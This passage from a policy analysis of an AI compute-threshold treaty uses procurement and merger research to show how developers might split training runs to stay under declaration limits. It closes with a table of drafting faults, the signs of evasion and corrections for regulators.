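A cluster of training runs just below the limit doesn't prove evasion, and neither do bank deposits just below $10,000. The pattern is more suspicious when several of the runs share an owner or a checkpoint. Fraud investigators look for a similar sign in procurement. IACRC's *Multiple contract awards just under procurement thresholds* gives the example of several $49,000 contracts to one company when the limit for awards without competition is $50,000.

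A split can also leave no cluster of values just below a threshold. *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) studied about 120,000 Colombian government contracts. Officials there estimate a contract's value themselves and must use a more complicated auction above each of two thresholds. To stay under the $7,112 threshold, an official with a $7,250 purchase could lower the estimate to $6,900 or divide the purchase into two contracts of $4,000. Lowering the estimate puts the contract just below the threshold, while dividing the purchase can leave both contracts far below it.

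The study compared officials with similar officials who had a higher threshold. Just below the lower threshold, the excess of contracts equaled 60 percent of the contracts the comparison group awarded in the surrounding range. Below the higher threshold, it was 27 percent. The contracts that Ivars and Olave Cruz identified as split did not clearly cluster around the higher threshold.

The training runs in the combined case used 4, 3, 2.5 and 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so a search for declarations just below 10^25 would find none of them.

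Ivars and Olave Cruz also looked for split contracts directly. They matched contracts of the same type from the same buyer if the dates were within seven days, the durations differed by less than seven days and the values were within 30 percent of each other. In the combined case, this method would match the two sites, which trained in the same months with similar amounts of compute. It would miss the subsidiary, which started eight months later under another name. Ivars and Olave Cruz call the method naive because a careful official could vary the dates and values. The checkpoint that each run started from would give the treaty's agency a better clue, provided that developers declare it.

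The agency also needs declarations of training runs well below the limit. The United States once abruptly raised the size below which mergers were exempt from advance notification. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) found that antitrust investigations of the newly exempt deals then fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. If a compute treaty required declarations only near the limit, the agency would have no record of the parts of a split run.

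### Drafting faults and their signs

Each sign in the table is a reason to examine the wording and the cases behind it, though some signs also have innocent causes. For example, the Planning Inspectorate's *Advice to Newark and Sherwood District Council* (2022) describes two neighbouring 49.9-megawatt solar farms in England that shared an agent and a landowner, and whose separate companies shared an address. These links gave the council reason to ask whether it should treat the farms as one project, but did not settle the question.

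| Drafting fault | Sign | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The limit applies to each run or site separately | Declarations cluster just below the limit, and several have a common checkpoint | Count everything that went into the weights |
| The counting window is a calendar year | Training stops in December and resumes from the same checkpoint in January | Count the whole lineage |
| Only majority-owned companies count together | Owners hold 49 percent, or form partnerships with no majority owner, as in the Beazer case | Count the training whoever owns the company |
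| Contractors' work doesn't count | Developers with few chips of their own release models that need far more | Count work done on a developer's behalf |
| Fine-tuning counts only if the starting model is already over the limit | Base models stop just below the limit and then receive very large "fine-tuning" runs | Add later training to every model's total |
| Small additions are exempt without an overall cap | One model has a long series of additions, each just under the exemption | Cap the exempt total for each model |
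| Public synthetic data is exempt even if the developer published it | Developers publish datasets shortly before training on them | Exempt only data that others had already published |
| The margin of error is wide | Developers' estimates are regularly lower than estimates from chip records | Count the top of the range |
| Developers declare only runs near the limit | Finished models appear with no record of their earlier training | Require declarations from about 1 percent of the limit |
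| Providers report their total sales of computation | Every large provider reports, but the reports identify no suspicious customer | Apply the threshold to each customer |
| Runs count together because they share an input | Unrelated firms keep asking for rulings or proving that they worked separately | Count only results that went into the same weights |
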